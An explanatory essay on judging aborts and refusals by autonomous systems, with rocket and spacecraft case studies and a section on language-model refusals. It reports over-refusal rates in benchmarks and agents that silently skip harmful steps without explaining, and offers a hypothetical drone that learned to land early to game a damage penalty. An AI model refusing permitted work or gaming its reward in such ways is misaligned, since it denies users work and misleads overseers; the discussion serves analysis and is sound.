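# When an autonomous system stops on its own: judging unexpected aborts and refusals

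## What a self-initiated stop is and what verdicts are possible

An autonomous system carries out a task for long stretches without a person directing each step. A self-initiated stop is an abort, handover or refusal that the system begins without an order from its operator, the person or team responsible for the system while it works. For example, a launch computer may shut down a rocket's engines on the pad, or a spacecraft may abandon a manoeuvre and enter safe mode, a reduced state in which it waits for instructions. An autopilot may hand control back to the pilots, and a language model may decline a request. The trigger is the signal or piece of evidence that sets off the stop.

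The operator then has to work out why the system stopped, and the stop itself reveals little about the cause. An engine that shuts down because a pump is failing looks the same from the control room as one that shuts down because a sensor is failing.

Refusals in words are not much easier to interpret. Language models learn to decline both questions they cannot answer and requests that break safety rules. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using closely matched questions, such as requests for the phone number of a person who does not exist and of a real person. The replies look much alike, and the processing behind them is also similar up to a point. Son and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity shifts between a question it refuses and a near-identical one it answers. In three small open models,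 and a retrained version of each, the shifts for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean the same direction). The features that distinguish the two kinds emerged mainly in later layers. Some replies that look like refusals are not. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) audited harmless replies that four small models gave to harmful requests when answering in Chinese or Hindi. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals and 51.5% were excuses about the language or unusable text.

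### The four verdicts

Adjudication is reaching a verdict on a stop after it has happened. Four verdicts are possible, and a hypothetical delivery drone that lands in a field two kilometres short of its customer can illustrate them all.

- Sound caution: stopping was reasonable on the evidence the system had at the time. The drone's wind gauge correctly showed gusts stronger than the drone could fly in.
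- Malfunction: a broken part, bad data or a software fault caused the stop. Ice jammed the gauge, which reported a gale on a calm day.
- Miscalibration: the system worked as built or trained, but its boundary for stopping was in the wrong place. The gauge correctly showed a light breeze, and the engineers had set the limit at a light breeze.
- Misalignment: the stop served an aim or disposition that the developers and operators did not intend. Training had penalised the drone's controller for every damaged parcel, and the controller had picked up a habit of landing early on long routes, because a parcel left in a field counts as undamaged.

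The main reason to keep the verdicts separate is that each calls for a different repair, but they can overlap. In the case of the iced gauge, landing was the right response to the reading, but the reading was wrong. Malfunction is the better verdict there because the gauge needs fixing, though the drone should still act on its gauge readings.

Miscalibration and misalignment are harder to tell apart in trained systems than in programmed ones, because nobody wrote the limit down. A model that stops too often may have learned the intended caution with a slightly wrong boundary, or it may have learned something else that happens to produce stops. A single episode is rarely enough to tell which.

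### Reasonable stops and lucky ones

People judging whether a decision was reasonable tend to be influenced by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate the quality of thinking behind a set of medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew everything relevant that the physician had known. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias, even among participants who said that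 outcomes should not count.

The Philosophers' Magazine article *not knowing everything that matters* explains three senses of "wrong" that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the available evidence supports, and in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's own beliefs were true. Parfit had people in mind, but a gauge reading can stand in for a belief. On the calm day with the iced gauge, landing was right relative to the reading but wrong relative to the facts. Whether it was right relative to the evidence depends on the drone's other instruments. If a second gauge showed still air and the software never compared the two, the available evidence was against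 landing.

Whether a stop counts as sound caution depends on the evidence available at the time. A stop can qualify even if it later proves unnecessary, but not if it saves the machine only by accident. If the iced gauge grounds the drone ten minutes before a storm that no instrument had picked up, the stop saves the parcel but isn't sound caution, because a broken gauge caused it.

Outcomes have some legitimate use in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a clue to what the decision maker knew, when the judge has no better way of finding out, and that people can learn the probabilities from the results of many similar decisions. One clean inspection after an abort is weak evidence about whether the abort was reasonable, but forty aborts from the same trigger, with nothing wrong after any of them, are fairly strong evidence that the threshold is too tight or that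 the danger is rarer than the engineers assumed. Outcomes are also harder to use with stops, because once the drone is on the ground, nobody learns what the gusts would have done to it.

### False aborts, missed aborts and the chance that the danger was real

A false abort is a stop made when the danger it guards against is absent, and a missed abort is a failure to stop when that danger is present. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, estimates both for a crewed rocket, where a false abort can end the mission and a missed abort can kill the crew.

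Lowering either the false-abort rate or the miss rate usually raises the other, because the trigger relies on a noisy reading. Suppose readings in safe runs follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and readings in dangerous runs follow one centered on 3 with the same spread. A system that stops when the reading exceeds 2 will abort 2.3% of safe runs and miss 15.9% of dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises false aborts to 15.9% and reduces misses to 2.3%. No threshold eliminates both errors while the curves overlap, but a better sensor can reduce both. With half the spread and a threshold of 1.5, each error rate falls to about 0.1%.

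Language models can also be at one extreme of this trade-off. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models decline to answer when the documents they are given are flawed. GPT-4o, by then an old model, missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

That model would score highly on a test that counts only missed aborts. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The tasks in each pair differ by one change that makes going ahead a mistake. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Averaged over 17 models, accuracy was 80.6% on the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% on the tasks they should have stopped. In 17.8% of the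 runs where the model should have stopped, it avoided the harmful step but neither refused nor asked a question, which leaves the operator with no explanation to assess.

After a stop, the operator wants to know how likely it is that the danger was real, and error rates alone do not give the answer. Bayes' rule does:

P(danger | stop) = P(stop | danger) × P(danger) ÷ [P(stop | danger) × P(danger) + P(stop | no danger) × P(no danger)]

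The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the share of all runs that are dangerous and end in a stop, and the denominator is the share that end in a stop for any reason.

Suppose a trigger catches 98% of real dangers and fires falsely in one safe run out of 1,000. If one run in 200 is dangerous, a million runs include 5,000 dangerous ones, and the trigger stops 4,900 of them. It also stops 995 of the 995,000 safe runs, so 4,900 of its 5,895 stops, or about 83%, are responses to real danger. Now suppose the same trigger is used where only one run in 10,000 is dangerous. A million runs then include 100 dangerous ones, and the trigger stops 98 of them along with about 1,000 safe runs. Only 98 of about 1,098 stops, or about 9%, are then responses to real danger.

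A stop with a 9% chance of being right may still be sound caution. In that example there are roughly ten false aborts for each danger caught, so stopping is the better choice on average if a missed abort does more than about ten times as much harm as a false one. The harm is easily that lopsided for a crewed rocket, but this is doubtful for a parcel delivery.

The entire difference between 83% and 9% comes from the base rate, P(danger), which is the weak point in practice. An airline can estimate it from a long record of flights, but for a one-off spacecraft or a model released last month, it is partly guesswork.

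### Legitimate grounds for declining an instruction

Many stops are refusals of an instruction, and physical danger is only one possible ground for them. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an order from a person:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it, now and normally?
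3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing it violate any norm?

If one of these conditions fails, the robot has grounds to refuse. Most earlier robots could do so little that lack of knowledge and lack of capacity were the only grounds they needed. Role and permissibility begin to matter once a robot can carry out orders that it should refuse.

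Briggs and Scheutz handled those two conditions with a short logical rule. The robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to abstain. Possible harm to anyone, including the robot, permits it to abstain. In their demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot adopts the goal, checks its sonar, and declines because there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the order, the robot has already stored the fact that support is missing, so the order fails earlier, at the permissibility rule, and the robot objects that walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The promise counts as an exception to the harm rule, so the robot walks.

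Two different checks thus led to refusals of the same order. An observer could tell the refusals apart only because the software looks up the fact that blocked the order and builds its reply from it. If it finds no specific reason, it only apologizes. The paper's rules also don't test whether the promise to catch the robot is true, so a person with no intention of catching it could have persuaded it to walk off the edge. The system was a proof of concept, and the researchers had partly written its explanations by hand. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that the phrasing of a robot's refusal matters as well as its grounds.

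### Where an AI model's stop can come from

A modern AI system's stated reason for a refusal may not be the real one, and several parts of the system can cause the refusal. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the part that runs the model step by step, carries out its tool requests and determines when the run ends. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes control mechanisms, such as limits and verification, in its definition.

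The most familiar source of a stop is the model's trained behaviour, which leads it to write a refusal as it would any other answer. A stop can also come from a safety classifier, a separate program that screens the conversation and can cut it off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, while a classifier's arrive with a refusal label and a policy category. The server reports a classifier refusal as a successful response, so an operator who watches only the error rate will miss it. Classifier refusals also tend to repeat until the developer removes or rewords the message that triggered them, or clears the conversation. Someone who did not know this could easily mistake the repeated refusals for the model's own.

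The harness can end a run for reasons unrelated to the content. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has separate labels for runs that reached their text length limit, that were cancelled, or that paused for human input. It also has labels for guardrails and classifiers.

Developers can also give the model an explicit stop command, and the wording of the prompt can strongly affect how often the model uses it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with ambiguous instructions and risky tools. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of the tasks when the prompt only offered the option to quit, and 72% when the prompt listed the situations in which it must quit. GPT-5's rate rose from under 1% to 12%. Neither model was retrained between the two conditions, so if one of those rates is too high or too low,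 whoever wrote the prompt is partly responsible for the miscalibration.

The source of a stop limits which verdicts are possible. If the harness sets too tight a length limit, or a classifier blocks chemistry homework, that component is miscalibrated, and the stop is not evidence about the model's aims. Misalignment is a claim about the model's trained behaviour, so an investigator needs to rule out the other sources before making it.

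When the stop comes from the model, investigators can often read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that people can monitor this text for bad intent because it is in human language. But the text may leave out what led the model to stop. One way to check is resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point in the recorded episode, often with the evidence edited, to see how often it stops again.

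## Rocket launches that shut themselves down

Engineers investigating an aborted launch have a dense stream of measurements from the rocket, and after a stop on the pad they can also take the engine apart. They can't rerun the launch from the moment it stopped, as investigators can with a language model. A false abort on the pad usually means some days of extra work, but one a few minutes into the flight can kill the crew.

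### Gemini 6

On the morning of 12 December 1965, Walter Schirra and Thomas Stafford sat in the Gemini 6 capsule on top of a Titan II rocket. Gemini 7 was already in orbit, and they were to meet it in the first rendezvous between two crewed spacecraft. The engines ignited at 9:54 and stopped 1.2 seconds later.

According to American Spacecraft's *Spirit of ’76*, which reproduces a chapter of NASA's history of the Gemini programme, an electrical plug had dropped out of the base of the rocket. The plug should come out only when the rocket rises, and its release starts a clock in the cabin. The clock started while the rocket was still on the pad, and the malfunction detection system shut the engines down. Spaceline's *Gemini 6A Fact Sheet* attributes the shutdown command to the Master Operations Control Set instead, but also identifies the plug as the cause.

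After the shutdown, Schirra had to decide whether to eject. If the rocket had risen even a few centimetres before the engines stopped, it would have fallen back onto the pad with 136 tonnes of propellant in a thin metal shell. Only the ejection seats could then have saved the crew. Kenneth Hecht, who ran the Gemini escape office, was surprised that they didn't eject. The running clock indicated that the rocket had lifted off, and in that case the ground rules, strictly followed, required ejection.

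Schirra had other signs of a lift-off. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Riding the Titan II*, he recalled that a light in the cabin indicated one and that the control room reported the clock running. But he had flown before, in the Mercury programme, and "my butt told me we hadn't left the pad", so he did not pull the ejection ring.

Schirra trusted his own sense of motion over the clock, the light and the radio call. Those three signals almost certainly all traced back to the same plug, so they amounted to one piece of evidence, and his sense of motion was independent of it. He also had to consider the danger of ejecting. Stafford expected the seats to subject them to more than 20 g, enough to cause a severe injury. Schirra did not reject the seats outright, and said later that after a real lift-off and a fall back to the pad, the choice would have been the seat or death.

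In a 1997 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *That Time NASA Almost Turned Two Astronauts Into Roman Candles* (2023), Stafford gave another reason to be glad they stayed. The cabin had held pure oxygen for an hour and a half, and he believed the seat rockets would have set their suits on fire. The danger had not shown up in NASA's sled tests of the seats because the engineers filled the test capsule with nitrogen. Stafford was speaking in hindsight, so the fire risk is little help in judging whether Schirra's choice was reasonable when he made it. The case for his choice is that he felt no movement and that ejecting was known to be violent.

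For the rest of that day, NASA officials and reporters thought the only problem was that a plug had pulled out. Martin, which built the rocket, found from its records that technicians had seated the plug properly. Tests then showed that some plugs fitted less tightly than others and came out more easily.

Meanwhile, engineers making a routine check of the thrust measurements noticed that thrust had started to fall before the plug came out. Staff from Aerojet, the engine's manufacturer, searched the engine overnight and in the morning found a plastic dust cover inside it. Months earlier, technicians in Baltimore had removed the gas generator, which drives the engine's pumps, for cleaning. They covered an open port to keep dirt out, and nobody removed the cover when the generator went back in. The port was on top of the engine, where people had to work with mirrors and by touch. According to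 Spaceline, the loss of thrust would have triggered an automatic shutdown even if the plug had stayed in place.

So the trigger was false, but stopping was right. By the definitions in the previous section, the stop counts as a malfunction, because a loose plug caused it, not the real fault. The shutdown logic still had some merit, since a lift-off signal from a rocket that isn't moving is good evidence that something is wrong, even if it doesn't show what.

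The first explanation, the loose plug, was correct and fully accounted for the shutdown. If the investigation had ended there, NASA would have fitted a tighter plug and tried again with the dust cover still in the engine. Instead, engineers fixed both problems, and Gemini 6 flew three days later and met Gemini 7. NASA's own accounts tend to give a single cause. NASA's photo caption *Liftoff* (1965) mentions only the plug, while a later NASA history page mentions only the dust cover.

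### STS-51-F

The space shuttle Challenger had two automatic engine shutdowns on mission STS-51-F. The first happened on the pad on 12 July 1985, after a coolant valve in one of the three main engines malfunctioned following ignition. All three engines shut down three seconds before the planned lift-off, according to NASA. The shutdown delayed the launch by 17 days.

The second came in flight, on 29 July. Each main engine had two temperature sensors, made from very thin platinum wire, on its high-pressure fuel pump. The wire's resistance rises with temperature, so the engine's controller could use it to calculate the pump's temperature. The controller shut the engine down if the temperature passed a limit known as the redline, because an overheating turbine can wreck the engine. But damage to the wire can also raise its resistance, which would make the calculated temperature too high. The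 controller could reject obviously impossible readings, but not wrong readings that were plausible.

Five minutes and 43 seconds after lift-off, both sensors on engine 1 read above the redline, and the engine shut down. According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report*, the shutdown led to the shuttle programme's first "abort to orbit", in which the crew continues to a lower orbit than planned. To reduce weight, the crew burned 4,134 pounds (about 1,900 kilograms) of propellant in the shuttle's smaller manoeuvring engines.

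At 8 minutes 13 seconds, one of the two sensors on engine 3 also gave a high reading. If the second sensor did too, the controller would shut down that engine as well, leaving Challenger with only one. Jenny Howard, the engineer watching the main engines in Mission Control, recommended turning off the automatic limits. About half a minute after the high reading, Mission Control radioed the crew, "Main engine limits to inhibit," which meant that a high temperature reading could no longer shut down an engine.

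The two remaining engines carried Challenger to orbit. Eleven days after launch, the Johnson Space Center's newspaper reported the result of a review of the engine data. According to NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), engineers concluded that the "probable" cause was failed sensors rather than an engine failure. The shutdown therefore counts as a malfunction, though a little doubt remains.

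### Overriding a stop in real time

Howard had live measurements from the engines but not that review, and she had just watched a second engine develop the same symptom as the first. It would be much less odd for two sensors of the same design to fail under the same heat and vibration than for two pumps to overheat within three minutes of each other because of unrelated faults.

This evidence was good but not conclusive. A fault in something the engines shared, such as their fuel supply, could in principle have overheated both. Disagreement between sensors also doesn't prove that the high one is broken. A NASA report on the engineering site GlobalSpec describes a ground test in which two of four turbine temperature readings began to climb 2.7 seconds after the start, while the other two and every other measurement of the engine's performance stayed normal. The high readings were correct,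 and about 2.3 seconds later pump vibration rose sharply and performance dropped.

In the two seconds or so after the readings began to climb, a controller could easily have blamed the sensors, but Howard had more time. When the call went up to Challenger, engine 3 had been running for half a minute since its first high reading, whereas in the ground test other signs of trouble had appeared within seconds. This favours a sensor fault, though other kinds of pump damage might develop more slowly.

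The override risked leaving an engine running while its turbine really was overheating, with no automatic protection for the rest of the climb. Leaving the limits on risked losing a healthy second engine before Challenger could reach orbit. The choice can be written as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a reading above the redline is real, *d* the chance that an overheating engine destroys the shuttle if it keeps running, and *s* the chance of losing the crew after a second shutdown. Turning the limits off is the safer choice when

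p × d < s

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%, *d* is 50% and *s* is 20%. Overriding the limits then carries a 5% risk of disaster, compared with 20% if the limits stay on and shut the engine down. Challenger could still reach orbit after losing the first engine, so *s* was much lower for that shutdown. If *s* was 1% and the other figures were the same, letting the first engine stop was safer than taking the 5% risk of an override, even with a 90% chance that the sensors were wrong. Howard's recommendation therefore depended on both her doubts about the sensor and how much Challenger needed the engine.

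On those figures, the override would still have been reasonable if engine 3 had come apart a minute later.

### Two aborts that answered real failures

On 11 October 2018, about two minutes after the Soyuz MS-10 spacecraft launched with Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague on board, one of the rocket's four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and struck the central stage. The automatic abort system pulled the capsule away, and both men landed safely in Kazakhstan. The Russian inquiry traced the collision to a sensor pin that workers had bent during assembly. Because of the bent pin, a vent that should have pushed the booster clear never opened.

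New Shepard NS-23, an uncrewed Blue Origin flight, ended in a similar way on 12 September 2022. The engine nozzle failed about a minute after lift-off, the capsule's escape motor fired, and the capsule came down under its parachutes while the booster crashed. Blue Origin concluded that the nozzle had run hotter than expected after a design change.

The verdict in both cases is sound caution, and it is firmer than for STS-51-F because the failures were physically obvious. A damaged sensor was at the root of the trouble on both Soyuz MS-10 and STS-51-F, but on the Soyuz it caused a real collision. Finding a broken sensor after an abort therefore doesn't show that the abort was false.

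Neither flight left anyone time to do what Howard did. NASA faces the same problem with the Space Launch System (SLS), its large rocket for crewed missions to the Moon. Prokop, Dorney and colleagues explain in *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* that the SLS needs automatic fault responses because some failures, such as those in engine combustion or steering, become critical very quickly. Engineers therefore have to decide before launch how to balance false aborts against missed ones.

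### Estimating false and missed aborts before flight

The SLS has more than 200 fault-management algorithms, covering over 1,600 failure scenarios. According to Prokop and colleagues, engineers estimate how much each abort algorithm reduces the chance of losing the crew, and compare this with the chance that it will fire when it shouldn't and lose the mission. An algorithm that rarely helps and sometimes misfires can do more harm than good.

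Engineers can find false aborts by flying the software without letting it act. SpaceX did this with the system that destroys a Falcon 9 rocket if it strays off course, running it in "shadow mode" on thirteen flights before relying on it in February 2017. Such trials can expose gross errors but provide little evidence about rare ones. Even thirteen flights without a mistake would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 21%. The system's design called for 99.9% reliability at that confidence level, which would take about 3,000 flights without a failure to show by flights alone.

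Engineers therefore calculate the rates from the failure rates of individual parts. Melcher and colleagues published a method for the SLS in 2015. Their worked example is low pressure in a propellant tank, which can be a warning of an explosion. Because the real SLS data are sensitive, the example mixes published and fictitious figures, so its results show how the method works and do not describe an actual rocket.

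The abort trigger uses four pressure sensors. They feed two electronics units, which pass the readings to three flight computers. Each computer averages the four readings and compares the result with a threshold of 25 pounds per square inch (psi). If the average stays below the threshold for a set time, called the persistence time, that computer recommends an abort. A longer persistence time filters out more momentary glitches but delays the response to a real leak. The example doesn't specify the persistence time.

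The second step is to work out what happens when sensors fail. Normal pressure is 40 psi, the dangerous pressure in the example is 20 psi, and the sensors read from 0 to 60 psi.

| True pressure | Sensor failure | Readings (psi) | Average (psi) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 psi (normal) | One reads 0 | 40, 40, 40, 0 | 30 | Correctly continues |
| 40 psi (normal) | Two read 0 | 40, 40, 0, 0 | 20 | False abort |
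| 20 psi (dangerous) | None | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | Correctly aborts |
| 20 psi (dangerous) | One reads 60 | 20, 20, 20, 60 | 30 | Missed abort |

One failed sensor is enough to cause a missed abort here, but a false abort takes two. One failed sensor out of four shifts the average by a quarter of its own error, which is 10 psi in both cases. Normal pressure is 15 psi above the threshold, so a 10 psi drop in the average doesn't trigger an abort. The dangerous pressure is only 5 psi below the threshold, so a 10 psi rise prevents one. By the same arithmetic, one sensor stuck at 60 psi would hide any true pressure between about 13.3 and 25 psi.

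Melcher and colleagues chose averaging for simplicity but mention selecting a middle value instead. If the computers took the midpoint of the two middle readings, the last case in the table would give 20 psi, and the abort would go ahead.

Another defence is data qualification, in which software discards suspect readings before the computers average them. In the example, it discards readings near 0 or 60 psi, which would prevent both errors in the table. But it would not catch a sensor stuck at 45 psi. If the true pressure were 20 psi, the average would be 26.25 psi and the trigger would miss the danger. Melcher and colleagues note that failures at in-between values are often more likely. The sensors on STS-51-F seem to have failed in roughly this way, giving wrong but believable readings.

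In the third step, the engineers add up failure rates for each part. For a pressure sensor, short circuits and lost signals push the reading to zero, at a combined rate of 10.4 failures per million hours. Cracks and gradual degradation leave the reading somewhere between zero and full scale, at 31.6 per million hours. Finding out how many of these in-between failures would cause false aborts, and how many would cause missed aborts, would take a large simulation, so Melcher and colleagues assume the worst case for each. They treat every in-between failure as a reading of zero when estimating false aborts and as a full-scale reading when estimating missed aborts.

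That gives 42 relevant failures per million hours for false aborts and 31.6 for missed ones. Over a ten-minute ascent, the chance of such a failure in a single sensor is about 7 in a million for false aborts and 5.3 in a million for missed ones. These are deliberate overestimates, so if they meet the safety requirement, nobody needs to do the harder analysis.

The fourth step combines the parts in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and traces it back to every combination of failures that could cause it. For instance, a false abort can occur if two of the three flight computers fail in a way that signals an abort. Each computer's hardware has about a 12.8 in a million chance of failing this way. If the failures were independent, the chance of two happening together would be about 0.0005 in a million.

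But computers can also fail together for a shared reason, such as a design flaw, a badly fitted cable or the vibration of the launch. Allowing for these common causes raises the chance that a pair fails to about 0.36 in a million, roughly 700 times what it would be if the computers failed independently. All the leading contributors to failure in the example are common causes, and redundant parts protect against them much less than multiplying the individual failure chances would suggest. Schirra's three lift-off signals could also have failed together for a shared reason.

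The fault tree gives a false-abort probability of 0.57 in a million per flight. If the pressure is low, the probability of missing it is 0.37 in a million. Shared faults in the computer hardware account for about three-quarters of the false-abort probability and more than two-thirds of the probability of a miss.

In the fifth step, Melcher and colleagues find that data qualification reduces false aborts by 10.7% and missed aborts by 10.3%, after subtracting failures of the software it adds. The gain is small because this software checks the sensors and their electronics, while most of the calculated risk comes from the computers.

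That last result is doubtful, because the fault tree doesn't match the second step. In the tree, the trigger works as long as any two of the four sensors work, but the table shows that a single sensor stuck at full scale is enough to hide a pressure of 20 psi. The chance that at least one of the four sticks this way is about 21 in a million, more than 50 times the tree's total for missed aborts. If every such failure produces a full-scale reading, as the method assumes, data qualification would catch it, and the benefit of data qualification would be far more than 10%, at least for a system that averages its readings.

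If the calculated false-abort rate were right and low pressure occurred on one launch in 10,000, then by Bayes' rule an abort from this trigger would be more than 99% likely to be real. The shuttle's history is some reason to be cautious about such figures. In 135 missions, a main engine shut down early in flight only once, on STS-51-F, probably because of faulty sensors. That was a different trigger on a different vehicle, and one event can't establish a rate. But the sensors shared a weakness, and the risk from shared weaknesses is the hardest kind to estimate in advance.

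The method also assumes that the 25 psi threshold is correct. Its estimates cover trigger malfunctions but not miscalibration, so they would not reveal a poorly set threshold like the one that stopped an engine burn on the NEAR spacecraft in 1998.

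## The NEAR spacecraft's aborted engine burn, 1998

NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) was a NASA spacecraft that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built and operated. It launched in February 1996 and by December 1998 was approaching the asteroid Eros. To go into orbit, it first had to match the asteroid's speed in four engine burns. The first and largest, on 20 December, was supposed to last 15 minutes and add 650 metres per second to the spacecraft's speed.

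The main engine ignited and shut down within a fraction of a second. Thirty-seven seconds later, the radio signal disappeared for 27 hours. Radio signals took almost 21 minutes to travel between NEAR and Earth, so nobody could step in as Jenny Howard had for Challenger. Even a command sent as soon as the shutdown showed up on Earth would have reached NEAR 41 minutes after it happened.

Status notes in NASA JPL's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998) show that the operators expected that NEAR had aborted the burn and entered safe mode. They were right, but without a signal they couldn't tell that it was also tumbling and using up its fuel. It lost 29 kg and reached Eros 13 months late.

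### A limit below the engine's normal jolt

NEAR's software monitored sideways acceleration during a burn, a possible sign that the thrust was out of control. According to the review board's final report, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the accelerometers took 100 readings a second. The software averaged them in groups of four and aborted the burn if an average exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared (m/s²).

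Averaging serves much the same purpose as the persistence time in a rocket's abort trigger. One stray reading of 0.30 m/s² and three zeros give an average of 0.075 m/s², which has no effect. But each average covered only 0.04 seconds, so a real jolt could easily last long enough to push the average over the limit. When the engine ignited, the sideways acceleration probably exceeded 0.15 m/s².

That jolt was a normal part of starting the engine. The engine started abruptly and sat on a separate propulsion module that projected from the base of the spacecraft, so the structure flexed at ignition and the accelerometers detected the movement.

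The stop was therefore caused by miscalibration. The accelerometers measured a real movement and the software compared it with the programmed limit, but the limit was too low. Hoffman and colleagues class the limit as a software error because it was one of the values in the tables that operators upload to the spacecraft. They warn that a wrong value can be as deadly as a coding mistake, and that these values need the same review and testing as code.

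In their view, the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the brief start-up, or at least averaged their readings more heavily or used a higher limit. A rough calculation suggests that ignoring them for a short time would have done little harm. NEAR weighed about 720 kg at the time, and its main engine produced 450 newtons of thrust, enough to accelerate it at about 0.6 m/s². Even if all that thrust had gone sideways for one second, it would have added only 0.6 m/s of unwanted speed, in a burn meant to add 650 m/s. Off-centre thrust would also start the spacecraft turning, which is a reason to ignore the accelerometers only briefly.

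### The same jolt in July 1997

The main engine had fired in space only once before, in July 1997, and the accelerometers recorded a very similar jolt. That jolt stayed under the limit, so the burn continued. Santo (2002), in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*, writes that the team could not explain the reading, took it for a measurement error and did nothing more about it. NEAR was the first of APL's 58 spacecraft to have an engine that burns fuel with a separate supply of oxidizer, so the team had little experience of how such an engine starts.

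Santo calls it "merely luck" that the 1997 burn didn't abort too, and notes that the spacecraft was 10% heavier then. The extra weight would have reduced the acceleration, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a push that gives 0.15 m/s² in 1998 would have given about 0.136 m/s² in 1997, still over the limit. Perhaps the structure flexed differently with fuller tanks, or the peak of the jolt fell across two groups of readings, which would have lowered both averages.

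Hoffman and colleagues fault the team for not recognizing the significance of the jolt. The criticism seems fair, although they were writing after the abort and outcome bias is a concern. The team had an unexplained sideways reading from an engine that would shut down if sideways readings got too high, and their next burn with that engine would be the most important of the mission. That was reason enough to investigate, even if the 1998 burn had succeeded.

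### What the spacecraft did after it stopped

Most of the harm came from what happened after the engine stopped. NEAR had to turn its solar panels toward the Sun and its antenna toward Earth. It could turn by firing small thrusters or by changing the speed of its reaction wheels, motor-driven wheels inside the spacecraft. Speeding up a wheel turns the spacecraft the opposite way without using fuel. The operators had set NEAR to steer with thrusters during the burn, but the script of commands that ran after an abort lacked the command to switch it back to the wheels.

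The thrusters immediately began a 19-degree turn and set the spacecraft rotating at about one degree per second. After 24 seconds the script cut their power, as intended, and the wheels took over by default. The wheels couldn't stop the rotation quickly enough, and NEAR turned past the direction of the Sun. The software then prepared a momentum dump, in which the thrusters fire to remove excess rotation. The thrusters first needed to warm up for 30 minutes, and a separate software error restarted the warm-up timer partway through.

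The first dump began 38 minutes after the abort and lasted almost five minutes. The thrusters still had power for a few seconds afterward. This would have been harmless if NEAR had been steering with its wheels, but because of the missing command, the software used the thrusters to turn the spacecraft back toward the Sun. This added so much rotation that a second dump began at once. When the second dump exceeded its five-minute limit, a protection rule switched control to a backup computer, which started up with the standard settings, including steering by wheels.

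The missing command should no longer have mattered at that point, but the situation got worse. Within three minutes the spacecraft's momentum was too high for the telemetry to register. The solar panels had turned away from the Sun, and 59 minutes after the abort the battery voltage fell so low that the power system switched off the data recorder. The protection rule switched between the two computers every five minutes to try to stop the excessive thruster use. After five switches it stopped intervening, as designed, and the later momentum dumps had no time limit. Eight more dumps followed over the next seven hours, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds. NEAR probably lost most of the wasted fuel in this period.

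NEAR eventually steadied itself with its panels facing the Sun and recharged its battery, though investigators never fully established how. On 23 December it flew past Eros and took more than 1,000 pictures. A new burn on 3 January succeeded, but by then, according to Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar in *NEAR Mission Design*, the spacecraft was almost a million kilometres from the asteroid. It went into orbit on 14 February 2000 with enough fuel for the planned mission but almost none to spare.

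The operators had partly prepared for an abort by loading a backup burn that NEAR could carry out the next day. Hoffman and colleagues think that without the script error, the team could probably have recovered the spacecraft in time for one of the backup burns and reached orbit in January 1999 as planned. If so, the badly set limit alone would have delayed the burn by a few days, and the missing command led to the 13-month delay in reaching orbit.

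The best limit is also higher if each stop carries some chance of a tumble, because a false abort then does more harm on average.

The script used for the 1997 burn contained the missing command, and the board could not find out when or why it disappeared. Between the two burns, the operators switched to a new scripting tool and had to transfer some of the old scripts by hand. A review on 7 December missed the omission, and the spacecraft's system engineer, who knew the whole design, did not take part. The team ran the burn commands on a simulator but did not simulate an abort. When investigators later simulated one, every run showed the damage that the script caused, so a single abort test before the burn would probably have revealed the problem.

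### Reconstructing the event

The team found the cause of the abort within two days, but explaining the rest of what happened took most of a year. The review board was not fully independent, because three of its eight members, including the chairman, worked for APL. Even so, the board was blunt in its report about the mistakes of APL's own operations team.

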